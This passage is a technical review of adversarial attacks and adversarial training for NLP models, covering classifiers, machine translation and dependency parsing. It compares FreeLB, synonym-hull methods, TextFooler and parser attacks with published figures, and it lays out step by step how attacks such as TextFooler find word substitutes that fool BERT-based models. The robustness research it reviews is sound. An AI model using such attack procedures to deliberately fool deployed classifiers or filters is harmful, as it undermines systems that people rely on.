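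The sparse perturbations produced more natural text, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. Barham and Feizi report a perplexity of 117.9 for the original reviews, 119.0 with sparse perturbations, 122.5 with all-token perturbations and 123.9 with the method of Sato and colleagues. Barham and Feizi also write that clear label reversals were rare with their own method, but they give no count.

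### Whether a perturbed word stays nearest to itself

A perturbed word is less likely to have a new meaning if its vector is still closer to the original word than to any other. Barham and Feizi note that the perturbed vectors in their examples tended to stay closest to the original word under all three methods, but they don't report how often. None of the other experiments described here measured this either.

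Figures from Miyato and colleagues give a rough estimate of how far each word moves. Their rescaling gives each of the 256 embedding dimensions a variance of 1, so a typical vector has a size of √256 = 16. A budget of 5 worked well on IMDb, where reviews average 239 words. If every word received an equal share, each would move by 5/√239, or about 0.3.

Two vectors of size 16 with a cosine distance of 0.36, such as "good" and "bad" after ordinary training, are 16 × √(2 × 0.36) ≈ 13.6 apart. "Good" would have to move half that distance, 6.8, towards "bad" before "bad" became the nearer word. Even using the whole budget of 5 on this one word would not move it far enough.

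This calculation assumes that both words have vectors of typical size. It also depends on the length of the text, because in a 20-word snippet an equal share would be 1.1 per word. Still, it suggests that all-token training on long reviews rarely turns a word into its opposite. In the "better" and "worse" example, the perturbation pointed towards the opposite word, but the vector may not have come close to it.

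### Staying among a word's synonyms

Xinshuai Dong and colleagues proposed a different limit in *Towards Robustness against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021). Their method, ASCC, keeps each word's vector inside the convex hull of the word and its synonyms, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all their vectors. If s₁ to s_m are the vectors of the word and its synonyms, every point in the hull has the form

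v′ = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_m s_m

where no weight w is negative and the weights add up to 1. For "film" with the synonyms "movie" and "picture", the hull is a triangle with a real word at each corner. A word without synonyms cannot move at all.

A small ball around "film" may not reach "movie", but the hull always contains both. However, the method needs a list of synonyms in advance, and if the list wrongly pairs two words, the model learns to ignore the difference between them.

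### Both approaches under the same attacks

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) trained BERT with ten existing defences and attacked each model with the same methods. These included TextFooler, which replaces words with others that have nearby word vectors, and BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to generate replacements that fit the context. An attack could try up to 50 substitutes for a word and change at most 30% of the words in AG News articles or 10% in IMDb reviews. It also had to keep the sentence similar to the original, according to an automatic measure.

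Li and colleagues also tested FreeLB++, their own version of FreeLB, which the friendly adversarial examples described earlier also relied on. Even without the limit ε, its perturbations can total at most tα plus the small random start, because each of the t steps has length α. Li and colleagues used 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDb, whereas Zhu and colleagues had used two or three on GLUE.

The table gives accuracy on unaltered and attacked texts. DNE, another method that trains inside synonym hulls, averages the model's outputs over many altered copies of each text.

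| Training | AG News, unaltered | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDb, unaltered | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| All tokens, FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| All tokens, TA-VAT | 94.8% | 31.0% | 45.0% | 93.0% | 28.2% | 19.2% |
| All tokens, FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |
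| Synonym hull, ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| Synonym hull, DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |

All-token training improved accuracy on unaltered text, while both hull methods reduced it. FreeLB++ resisted attacks best in every column except BERT-Attack on AG News, where FreeLB and TA-VAT did better. Without FreeLB++, the two approaches would be much closer, and DNE would lead under BERT-Attack on IMDb. Under a third attack, TextBugger, ASCC did better than FreeLB on AG News, 37.0% to 32.9%.

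The hull methods had a disadvantage because Li and colleagues deliberately gave them different synonyms from the attacker's. They argue that a real defender cannot know the attacker's list. The defenders' list came from GloVe word vectors, and Li and colleagues warn that neighbours in GloVe are not always synonyms.

When the hull methods trained on the attacker's own list, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC and from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE. Both were then well ahead of FreeLB but still behind FreeLB++. ASCC's accuracy on unaltered text fell further, from 92.3% to 91.4%, so the GloVe list probably did not cause its lower accuracy on that text.

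Li and colleagues mostly took the settings for the other methods from the original papers, but they tried a range of step counts for FreeLB++. Their separate test of budgets shows how much the choice of settings can matter. The table gives AG News results for individual all-token methods at different values of ε.

| Budget ε | PGD, unaltered | PGD, TextFooler | FreeLB, unaltered | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
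|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 or no limit | 95.2% | 45.2% | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

For PGD, a larger budget more than doubled accuracy under TextFooler, a bigger difference than most of those between methods in the previous table. This result also supports the concern about the SPACE experiments on code, where names could move much further than tokens under a shared budget. Li and colleagues write that accuracy on both unaltered and attacked text rises with the budget, but their FreeLB results contradict this, since accuracy on unaltered text was lowest without a limit and accuracy under BERT-Attack was highest at the smallest budget.

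Adding more steps eventually hurt performance too. FreeLB++ was most accurate on unaltered text with five steps and most robust with 30, and both measures declined beyond 30. Li and colleagues suggest that the perturbed examples had become too different from the originals.

The benchmark did not include edits that should change the answer, so it could not detect over-invariance. A model that ignored the difference between "better" and "worse" might look more robust, because it would keep its answer when an attack swapped the two. FreeLB++ allows larger perturbations than the other FreeLB variants, so it would be the most important one to test for over-invariance.

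### A wider test with smaller perturbations

In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) tested PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT on six datasets. They left out the hull methods because these need a list of synonyms, so their benchmark cannot show which of the two approaches is better, but it does independently test whether all-token training improves ordinary accuracy. Across four classification datasets and three pretrained models, FreeLB was more accurate than ordinary training in ten of twelve cases, equal in one and worse in one. The average gain was 0.4 points.

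The gains under attack were much smaller than in the earlier benchmark. The table shows BERT's accuracy under TextFooler. TTSO++ is Wang and Lin's own method, which does not perturb the input. During training, it divides the model's output scores by about ten before converting them to probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme.

| Training | SST-2 | MR film reviews | MRPC paraphrases | SciTail science statements |
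|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.6% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 44.5% |
| PGD | 8.7% | 12.9% | 9.9% | 50.2% |
| FreeLB | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 47.0% |
| TA-VAT | 10.7% | 8.3% | 8.7% | 52.2% |
| TTSO++ | 43.3% | 38.1% | 42.5% | 54.5% |

TTSO++ was far ahead on three of the four datasets and took about 1.1 times as long to train as an undefended model. FreeLB took 2.2 to 3.1 times as long, and PGD 4.1 to 10.2 times.

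Part of this lead may come from how the attacks work. TextFooler looks for words whose replacement lowers the model's confidence in the right answer. If a model is almost completely certain, replacing a word hardly changes its confidence, so the attack has little to guide it. Wang and Lin discuss this problem, known as an illusion of robustness, and present TTSO++ as a remedy. But dividing the scores by ten in training can also lead a network to produce larger scores, and if the division is left out during testing, the model becomes extremely confident. Wang and Lin ran the attacks with default settings, which do not correct for this.

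Wang and Lin also restricted the all-token methods to small perturbations. PGD and FreeLB took five steps of length 0.03 from a random start of at most 0.05, so their perturbations could not exceed 0.2, and the stated limit of 1 had no effect. With the same step size, FreeLB++ could reach about 0.95 in its 30 steps. In the 2021 benchmark, FreeLB++ was most accurate on unaltered text with five steps, but its robustness kept improving up to 30. Wang and Lin did not test FreeLB++, so their results do not show how all-token training with larger perturbations would compare with TTSO++.

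## Translation and parsing: where most word changes alter the right output

A classifier sorts sentences into a few categories, so very different sentences can share a right answer. Almost every sentence needs its own translation, however. Replacing "film" with "meal" in "The film was good" leaves the review positive, but the French translation must change from "Le film était bon" to "Le repas était bon". If training keeps the old translation, the assigned output is stale, meaning it no longer fits the sentence.

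Parsing works out how the words of a sentence depend on each other. This change leaves the correct parse the same, because "film" and "meal" play the same grammatical role, but other one-word changes alter it. Substitutions must therefore keep the meaning for translation and the grammatical structure for parsing.

Stale outputs are more common in translation and parsing than in classification, but they are only partly wrong. If "film" becomes "meal" in "The film was good," the old translation, "Le film était bon," still has three of its four words right, so a model can learn something from it. A film review's label is a single value, so a stale one is entirely wrong.

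### Keeping the source, spoiling the translation

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed that an attack on a translation model should preserve the sentence's meaning in the source language but make the model's translation lose it. Without the first condition, an attacker could replace "friendly" with "hostile" and count the changed translation as an error, although the change is correct.

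Their score combines the two conditions. Let x be the source sentence, x̂ its altered version and y the reference translation. Let t and t̂ be the model's translations of x and x̂, and let s be a similarity between 0 and 1. The relative loss in the target language and the score are

d = ( s(y, t) − s(y, t̂) ) / s(y, t)

S = s(x, x̂) + d

where d is set to zero if the translation did not get worse. Suppose an attack lowers the translation's similarity to the reference from 0.6 to 0.45, so that d is 0.25. If the source similarity is 0.9, S is 1.15. A score above 1 means that the translation lost a larger share of its similarity than the source did.

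To choose a similarity measure, Michel and colleagues asked people to rate pairs of sentences from 0 to 5 and compared the ratings with three automatic metrics. chrF, which counts the short character sequences that two texts share, matched the ratings best. Its correlation with them was 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English, compared with 0.42 and 0.36 for BLEU.

These correlations are moderate, and one of the paper's examples shows how chrF can go wrong. The attack changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", which a French reader would easily understand, yet the source similarity was only 0.54. The model's translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969", losing the month. The measured loss was zero because the reference happened to begin with "This is", so the attack scored 0.54 even though it did what the criterion requires.

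### Three ways to replace a word

The attack uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement would raise the loss. For a word with embedding v and gradient g, the estimate for a replacement with embedding v′ is (v′ − v) · g. Michel and colleagues replaced three words per sentence and compared three rules for choosing the replacements:

- The unconstrained attack can use any word in the vocabulary.
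- The nearest-neighbour attack can use only the ten words whose embeddings are closest to the original's.
- The character-swap attack exchanges neighbouring letters inside a word to produce a misspelling that is not in the vocabulary. If that fails, it repeats the last letter.

In "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the unconstrained attack replaced "Pourquoi" with "construisant" ("building"), the nearest-neighbour attack replaced it with "interrogez" ("interrogate"), and the character swap changed it to "Puorquoi".

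The table gives the results for French-to-English translation with a recurrent network that reads whole words. The scores in the last column are calculated from the paper's figures in the other two columns.

| Attack | Source similarity | Relative loss in translation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 1.00 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.93 |
| Swapped characters | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.10 |

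The unconstrained attack removed about 26% of the similarity on both sides. A model that faithfully translated the altered sentences might lose about as much similarity, so this result is weak evidence that the model made mistakes.

Nearest neighbours scored worst because the restriction raised source similarity by only three points but reduced the damage to the translation by two fifths. The smaller damage is unsurprising, since the search had only ten candidates per word, all a short distance away.

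The small gain in similarity has two likely causes. The first is that words with similar embeddings often differ in meaning, as "interrogez" and "pourquoi" do. *Adversarial Training with Contrastive Learning in NLP* (2021), which perturbed one word per sentence in translation training, also reports that assuming close embeddings mean similar words can harm training. The second cause is that chrF gives a low score to a synonym with a different spelling and a high score to a misspelling. When Michel and colleagues measured source similarity with METEOR, which counts synonyms as matches, nearest-neighbour substitutions scored higher than character swaps in Czech and German, but not in French.

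In the same calculation for their other results, which cover three source languages and four types of model, nearest neighbours come last in ten of twelve cases and character swaps score above 1 in all twelve. Character swaps succeed against the network in the table partly because it has a fixed vocabulary of 40,000 words. It replaces every word outside that list with the same "unknown" token, so a misspelling hides the word from the model. The French score was slightly lower, at 1.08, against a similar network that splits words into parts.

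### Training on the altered sentences

Michel and colleagues then trained the whole-word network on altered sentences while keeping the original translations. Their training loss is

(1 − α) L(x, y) + α L(x̂, y)

When α is 1, the model trains only on altered sentences, and when α is 0.5, the original and altered versions count equally. Training used the unconstrained attack and character swaps, but not nearest neighbours. The table gives chrF (0 to 100) on clean test sentences and the relative loss under character swaps, where lower is better.

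| Training | Clean, Czech | Clean, German | Clean, French | Loss, Czech | Loss, German | Loss, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.21 | 49.30 | 55.67 | 24.11% | 24.94% | 23.60% |
| Any word, α = 1 | 41.38 | 46.15 | 53.39 | 25.99% | 26.24% | 25.67% |
| Character swaps, α = 1 | 43.74 | 48.85 | 55.60 | 16.46% | 17.19% | 15.72% |
| Any word, α = 0.5 | 43.68 | 48.60 | 55.55 | 26.52% | 27.26% | 24.92% |
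| Character swaps, α = 0.5 | 44.57 | 49.14 | 55.88 | 20.41% | 20.24% | 16.08% |

Training only on unconstrained substitutions lowered translation quality on unaltered text by 2.3 to 3.2 points. Michel and colleagues think the likely cause is that the original translation, still used as the reference, is often unacceptable for the altered sentence. Adding the original sentences back to the training data removed most of the drop. Training with character swaps lowered quality by at most half a point, and with α at 0.5 it slightly improved quality for two of the three language pairs.

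This experiment is better evidence that stale outputs do harm than the comparison between SPACE and all-token training on code, because both attacks here replaced the same number of words. However, the attacks also gave the model different kinds of input. A misspelled word reaches this network as an unknown token, so the model learns to guess a missing word from its context, while an unconstrained substitution teaches it that "construisant" can mean "why". The experiment suggests that a wrong word is more harmful than a missing one, but it does not test replacements that are real words with the right meaning.

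The robustness results are narrower because Michel and colleagues tested these models only against character swaps, which gave training on swaps an obvious advantage. Training on unconstrained substitutions made the models slightly more vulnerable in all six comparisons. Testing against unconstrained substitutions would also have been flawed, because it would have rewarded over-invariance.

### Nearest neighbours with and without an attack

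*Doubly-Trained Adversarial Data Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (Tan, Ding and colleagues, 2021) compares training on plain nearest-neighbour replacements with training on an attack designed to preserve the source meaning. The attack pairs the model with a second one that translates in the opposite direction, and both use the same source-language embeddings.

1. Freeze both models except for the shared embeddings.
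2. Adjust these embeddings to minimise −λL₁ + (1 − λ)L₂, where L₁ is the loss of the model under attack and L₂ is the loss of the reverse model. This makes the first model worse while keeping the second one accurate.
3. Give each token in a training sentence a 30% chance of changing. Four fifths of the changes replace the token with the one whose original embedding is closest to the token's adjusted embedding, and the rest delete it.
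4. Train the first model on the altered sentences with their original translations.

If the English-to-Chinese model can still produce the Chinese sentence from the English one, the adjusted embeddings have presumably kept much of the meaning of the Chinese words. In one test, 15 passes of the attack lowered the Chinese-to-English BLEU score from 22.8 to 10.9, while the English-to-Chinese score fell only from 36.0 to 32.4.

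The table shows what share of its BLEU score each model lost when Tan and colleagues replaced or deleted 30% of the tokens in the test sentences. All translations are into English.

| Training | Replaced, Chinese | Replaced, German | Replaced, French | Deleted, Chinese | Deleted, German | Deleted, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 44% | 50% | 63% | 74% | 74% |
| Extra training, unaltered text | 21% | 44% | 49% | 60% | 73% | 73% |
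| Plain nearest neighbours | 15% | 40% | 46% | 59% | 72% | 73% |
| Attack with reverse model | 12% | 37% | 45% | 56% | 69% | 71% |

The attack did best in every column, even though the test replacements came from the same procedure as the plain-neighbour training. Tan and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they claim that the attack was more robust in all their tests. Under COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, plain-neighbour training had the smallest drop on German text with 10% of tokens replaced.

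It is also unclear whether the reverse model caused the improvement. Plain replacement involves no attack, and Tan and colleagues did not train on an attack without the reverse model. When they varied λ from 0.2 to 0.8, reducing the reverse model's weight from 80% to 20%, BLEU changed by at most 0.3 points.

The test also has the same weakness as the training data, because it replaces up to 30% of the tokens but keeps the original reference translation. If a replacement changes the meaning, the old translation can score higher than a faithful translation of the new sentence. Some of the measured robustness may therefore be over-invariance.

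Such training may also matter less for larger models. *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that the attacks tested generally had low success rates, and attributes this to the architecture of modern translation models and the amount of computation and data used to train them.

### Changing the translation along with the source

A method can update the reference translation when a word change alters the meaning, rather than allow only changes that preserve it. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*. They argue that requiring the same meaning leaves few possible changes, and that small edits often alter the meaning anyway. In their example, replacing the Chinese word for "huge" with the word for "light" reverses the meaning.

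One method replaces a phrase in the source sentence and finds the corresponding phrase in the reference translation. A language model, given both sentences, then replaces that phrase with a new one. The reference translation therefore changes with the source, but the new version is only as reliable as the language model's prediction.

The search has to detect translation errors without knowing the correct translation. An earlier method translated the altered sentence into the other language and back, then checked how closely the result matched the altered sentence. A poor match may come from the model that translates back, so Lai and colleagues add a second round trip, from the translation to the source language and back. If the result closely matches the translation, the back-translation model is probably working, and the error comes from the model under test.

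For English to German, Lai and colleagues accept an example if similarity falls by more than half from its usual level on the first round trip and by less than half on the second. For example, a pair counts as a real error if similarity falls from 0.8 to 0.3 on the first trip (a 63% loss) and from 0.8 to 0.6 on the second (a 25% loss). They report that training on such pairs made translation substantially more robust and worked well on clean text.

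### How one verb changes a parse

A dependency parser links each word in a sentence, except one called the root, to another word called its head. In the usual Stanford scheme, "writer" is the root of "I am a writer", and the other three words attach to it. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) considers an attack that replaces "am" with "fire". In "I fire a writer", the root is "fire", and both "I" and "writer" attach to it. The single substitution changes the correct parse for three of the four words, all except "a", which still attaches to "writer".

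This also stops a gradient search after its first step, because calculating the next gradient requires the correct tree for the new sentence, which nobody has supplied.

How much the tree changes depends on the annotation scheme. Some schemes make a linking verb such as "am" the root, so replacing "am" with "fire" leaves every link in place and changes only the grammatical label of "writer". *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Neural Network-based Dependency Parsing Models* (Zheng, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) used such a scheme, which makes its correct trees less sensitive to this kind of change.

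### Substitutions meant to keep the tree

Zheng and colleagues wanted to reuse the correct tree, known as the gold tree, of the original sentence. They therefore imposed three constraints on each substitution:

- The new word must fit the context. BERT supplies the candidates.
- It must have the same part of speech as the old word, according to an automatic tagger.
- Pronouns, articles, conjunctions, numerals, punctuation and a few other classes stay unchanged.

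The meaning may change, so "dog" can replace "cat". But these rules do not always preserve the parse tree. The part-of-speech rule would allow swapping "am" and "fire", because they have the same tag in the standard English scheme.

Researchers attacked a well-known neural parser on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank. The white-box attack uses the parser's gradients, while the black-box attack only compares its outputs. When up to 15% of the words could be changed, the white-box attack caused new errors in 77% of sentences and the black-box attack in 51%. The share of words attached to the correct head fell from 95.5% to 80.4% under the white-box attack and to 88.7% under the black-box attack. In one example, replacing "stock" with "exchange" in "the futures and stock markets" caused four wrong links.

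Three researchers with experience in parsing then compared 100 sentences with their altered versions for each attack. They judged that the structure stayed the same in 80% of the white-box examples and 75% of the black-box ones. Even if every white-box example with a changed structure had been counted as a success, excluding those examples would still leave the parser fooled on about 57% of sentences.

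Attack success also depended on the kind of word changed. When Zheng and colleagues limited their white-box attack to one part of speech, it succeeded on 37% of sentences by changing adjectives, 65% by changing nouns and 87% by changing prepositions. Their main experiments had not changed prepositions. The parser may be weak on prepositions, but they also help determine which word a phrase attaches to, so the original tree is least trustworthy when a preposition changes.

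A second attack relaxed the rules for substitutes. It changed up to three words in one phrase and counted only new errors inside another phrase whose words stayed the same. The internal structure of the unchanged phrase should usually remain valid whatever the new words are. The white-box version succeeded on 40% of eligible sentences, or 29% if at least one word had to separate the two phrases.

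For adversarial training, Zheng and colleagues altered half of the training sentences, kept their original parse trees, and added the altered sentences to the original data. The table gives the percentage of words attached to the correct head.

| Parser reads | Training examples added | Clean | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | None | 95.52 | 88.69 | 80.35 |
| Words | Black-box | 95.59 | 90.03 | 80.82 |
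| Words | White-box | 95.16 | 89.98 | 88.87 |
| Characters | None | 95.73 | 85.89 | 83.25 |
| Characters | Black-box | 95.55 | 92.93 | 84.10 |
| Characters | White-box | 95.34 | 89.89 | 86.56 |

Training on white-box examples helped against both the white-box and black-box attacks, while training on black-box examples did little against the white-box attack. White-box training lowered accuracy on clean text by 0.4 to 0.5 points across the three types of parser. Zheng and colleagues describe the drop as little or none, and it is small, but it means roughly a tenth more errors.

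### Stricter filters

Wang, Che and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look into the Robustness of Neural Dependency Parsers*, thought many of these substitutions were poor, such as changing "had spent at least 25 years" to "were spent at least 25 years". They collected candidate words from BERT, a synonym dictionary and two other sources, then applied four filters. A substitute had to have the same part of speech as the original word, have a similar embedding, pass a grammar checker, and leave the sentence almost as predictable to a language model as before.

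The table shows the effect of adding the filters one at a time. The original sentences had a perplexity of 128.

| Filters | Attack success | Words attached correctly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 89% | 72.2% | 326 |
| + similar embedding | 75% | 79.9% | 287 |
| + grammar checker | 71% | 81.5% | 255 |
| + predictability | 44% | 89.0% | 140 |

With the filters, half of the apparent successes disappeared. Some of them were probably invalid, but the filters also left the attack with far fewer substitutions to try. BERT suggested an average of 29 candidates per word, and only about one for every two words passed the filters. The drop in successes therefore does not measure how many substitutions had changed the correct parse tree.

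Three annotators found that the full method preserved the structure in 85 of 100 sentences, which still left 15 whose original parse trees no longer matched. Zheng and colleagues reported 75% for their black-box attack, but with samples of this size, the ten-point difference could be partly chance.

Wang and colleagues created an adversarial example for every training sentence, twice the proportion that Zheng and colleagues used. For a parser with RoBERTa embeddings, the attack's success rate fell from 46.1% to 29.5%, and accuracy under attack rose from 92.1% to 95.3%. Across eight parsers, clean accuracy fell by at most 0.16 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the better quality of their examples.

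The figures from Zheng and colleagues only partly support that explanation. Their black-box examples had more stale trees but lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.18 points, though with half as many examples. Their white-box examples preserved the structure slightly more often but lowered clean accuracy more. The loss in accuracy therefore does not simply increase with the share of stale trees. Wang and colleagues did not train a parser on unfiltered substitutions, which would have tested the effect of the filters directly.

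Some of the improvement may come from a larger vocabulary. When Wang and colleagues allowed only substitutes that appeared in the parser's training data, attack success fell from 55% to 46%. Adversarial training adds many new words to that data, which could help even if the search for harmful ones had no benefit.

### Asking other parsers for the new tree

Han and colleagues let the tree change and use two other parsers to find the new one. If both give the same tree for an altered sentence and the parser under attack gives a different one, they treat the shared tree as correct. For the attacked parser A and reference parsers B and C, an altered sentence earns the score

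−f(A, B) − f(A, C) + f(B, C)

Han and colleagues describe f as the difference between two trees, but the formula rewards the intended result only if f measures how much the trees agree. A text generator learns to produce high-scoring sentences and is also rewarded for fluency and for staying close to the original meaning. It can rewrite the whole sentence. For example, it changed "But fund managers say they're ready" to "But investors say they're interested".

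The baseline takes one gradient step in embedding space and replaces each word with the one nearest to the result, without any syntactic constraint. In a human check of 50 sentences per method, the parser attached 18.3% of words wrongly in the generator's sentences and 10.8% in the baseline's. The automatic check, which counted the two reference parsers' agreement as correct, gave 24.1% for the generator. The two checks used different samples, but the gap between 18.3% and 24.1% suggests that agreement between two parsers is an imperfect substitute for a human annotator.

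Han and colleagues then retrained the parser with 2,000 additional sentences, using the trees on which the reference parsers agreed. Two controls in the table use ordinary news sentences to test whether the parser improves simply by learning from the reference parsers.

| Additional sentences | Words attached correctly, clean text |
|---|---|
| None | 95.42% |
| One-step word replacement | 95.54% |
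| News, reference parsers agree | 95.51% |
| News, reference parsers agree and the attacked parser differs | 95.46% |
| Generated sentences | 95.63% |

The generated sentences produced a gain of 0.21 points, and ordinary news sentences produced about half as much. Over five runs, the generated sentences beat the news controls by an average of 0.08 points, which was statistically significant. With one-step replacement, the lead was 0.09 points, but Han and colleagues ran that comparison only once.

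Robustness hardly changed. In a human check of 50 sentences, the share with at least one error fell from 72% to 70%, a difference of one sentence, and the share of wrongly attached words fell from 18.3% to 17.0%. Han and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻¹⁸ for both changes, which is not credible for a sample this small.

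## Synonym attacks: whether the labels survive

Many attacks on text classifiers replace words with supposed synonyms, on the assumption that the correct label stays the same. When researchers asked people to label texts before and after such changes, the labels usually matched, but people were much less willing to agree that the meaning was unchanged. Training on synonyms can also make a model ignore antonyms, though this seems to depend on the synonym list and the training method.

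### From a word to its substitute

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, one of the attacks in the sentence-classification benchmarks. It applies the usual filters in sequence:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how far the model's confidence in the right label falls. Rank the words by this drop, leaving out very common ones such as "the".
2. For the highest-ranked word, collect the 50 words with the most similar vectors, and discard any below a minimum cosine similarity. The vectors are "counter-fitted", which means that their designers pulled synonyms together and pushed antonyms apart.
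3. Keep only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word.
4. Insert each remaining candidate into the text. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole text into one vector, then compares the new text with the old. Discard the candidate if the two vectors are not similar enough.
5. If any remaining candidate changes the model's answer, use the one that keeps the text most similar, and stop. Otherwise, use the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most, and move on to the next word.

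PWWS takes candidate synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by sense. BERT-Attack and BAE instead use words that BERT predicts would fit the context.

### Where the filters fail

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked crowd workers whether single word replacements from these four attacks preserved the meaning. For each attack, the workers rated 100 word pairs without context and another 100 within an 11-word excerpt. The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 5 for "somewhat agree".

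| Attack | Source of candidates | Minimum sentence similarity | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Rated above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 0.878 | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet | none | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions | 0.2 | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | BERT's predictions | 0.936 | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

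PWWS lost more than a point when the workers could read the context, probably because WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word and the attack does not check which sense applies. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) also identifies this problem. Word vectors do not separate senses either. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man who shows the ransom money.

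A replacement word can have a similar vector and the same part of speech but a different meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a film review in which TextFooler turned a "riveting" and "romantic ride" into a "baffling" and "sappy motorbike". "Riveting" and "baffling" are both adjectives, so the part-of-speech filter allowed the swap. The filter can also miss grammatical errors when a word belongs to two classes. For example, TextFooler replaced the verb "biking" with "motorcycle" because "biking" can also be a noun.

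BERT predicts words that fit the context, but many words that mean the opposite of the original also fit. *Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which BAE replaced "bad" with "great" in a review comparing a film to "a bad high school production of grease". The model classified the altered review as positive, and this counted as a successful attack.

BAE has the strictest sentence filter of the four attacks but the lowest ratings. A single word contributes only part of a sentence's vector, so a substitution can reverse the meaning and still pass the filter. Jin and colleagues also note that the encoder is less sensitive to changes in meaning in texts under 20 words.

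TextFooler's sentence filter is also weak because it compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original. A cosine similarity of 0.878 corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees between two vectors. Three replacements could each turn the vector that much in the same direction, for a total of about 86 degrees and a similarity to the original of only 0.07. When Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85% to 25% on AG News articles and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

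### Four questions about the same attack

Jin and colleagues ran their own human evaluation of TextFooler on 100 film-review sentences and 100 examples from SNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Two native English speakers judged each task. They gave the original and altered versions the same label in 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the SNLI examples. They also rated the two versions as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the ratings averaged 0.91 for the film reviews and 0.86 for SNLI.

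Morris and colleagues thought "similar" was too vague, since people may call two long texts similar if only a few words differ. They instead asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and proposed 4, or "agree", as the minimum for a valid attack. TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and an older attack that uses a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70.

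Hauser and colleagues drew the harshest conclusion, that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks did not preserve the meaning. This is an estimate, because their workers rated single replacements and not whole attacked texts. They counted an attack as valid only if every replacement in it was valid, and calculated

P(valid attack) = p(1)v + p(2)v² + p(3)v³ + …

Here p(i) is the share of attacks that replace i words, and v is the share of single replacements that people accept. If v is 24%, an attack with three replacements is valid only 1.4% of the time. The estimated share of valid attacks overall was about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE.

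The calculation assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this probably makes the estimate too high, partly because people are less likely to accept several changes together. But good replacements may also cluster in certain texts, which would make the estimate too low. In the extreme case, if 24% of texts had only good replacements and the rest had only bad ones, 24% of attacks would be valid however many words they changed.

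| Audit of TextFooler | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Label of the whole text | Same in 92% (film reviews) and 85% (SNLI) |
| Jin and colleagues | Similarity of the whole text, 0 to 1 | 0.91 and 0.86 |
| Morris and colleagues | Whether the changes preserve meaning, 1 to 5 | 3.28 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Whether one replacement preserves meaning, 1 to 7 | 3.47, with 24% above 5 |
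| Hauser and colleagues | Every replacement in a text (calculated) | About 4% valid |

Asking about labels rather than meaning explains only part of the gap, since Jin and colleagues' judges gave nearly the same figures for both. The wording of the question seems to matter more. On film-review sentences from the same collection, Morris and colleagues obtained an average of 3.37 out of 5 (0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), while Jin and colleagues obtained 0.91. Instructions matter too. In Hauser and colleagues' first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, perhaps because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers then added a note explaining the task.

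The attacks may also have differed. Jin and colleagues describe a minimum word similarity of 0.7, but both later audits give TextFooler's minimum as 0.5, which allows worse substitutes. Jin and colleagues' film-review examples also came from an attack on an older recurrent network, while the later audits used attacks on BERT.

Going from single replacements to whole texts accounts for the rest of the gap, from 24% to about 4%. A classifier, however, needs correct training labels, and a label can stay correct even when the text's meaning changes. Hauser and colleagues never asked for labels, so their result does not imply that 96% of the training labels would be wrong.

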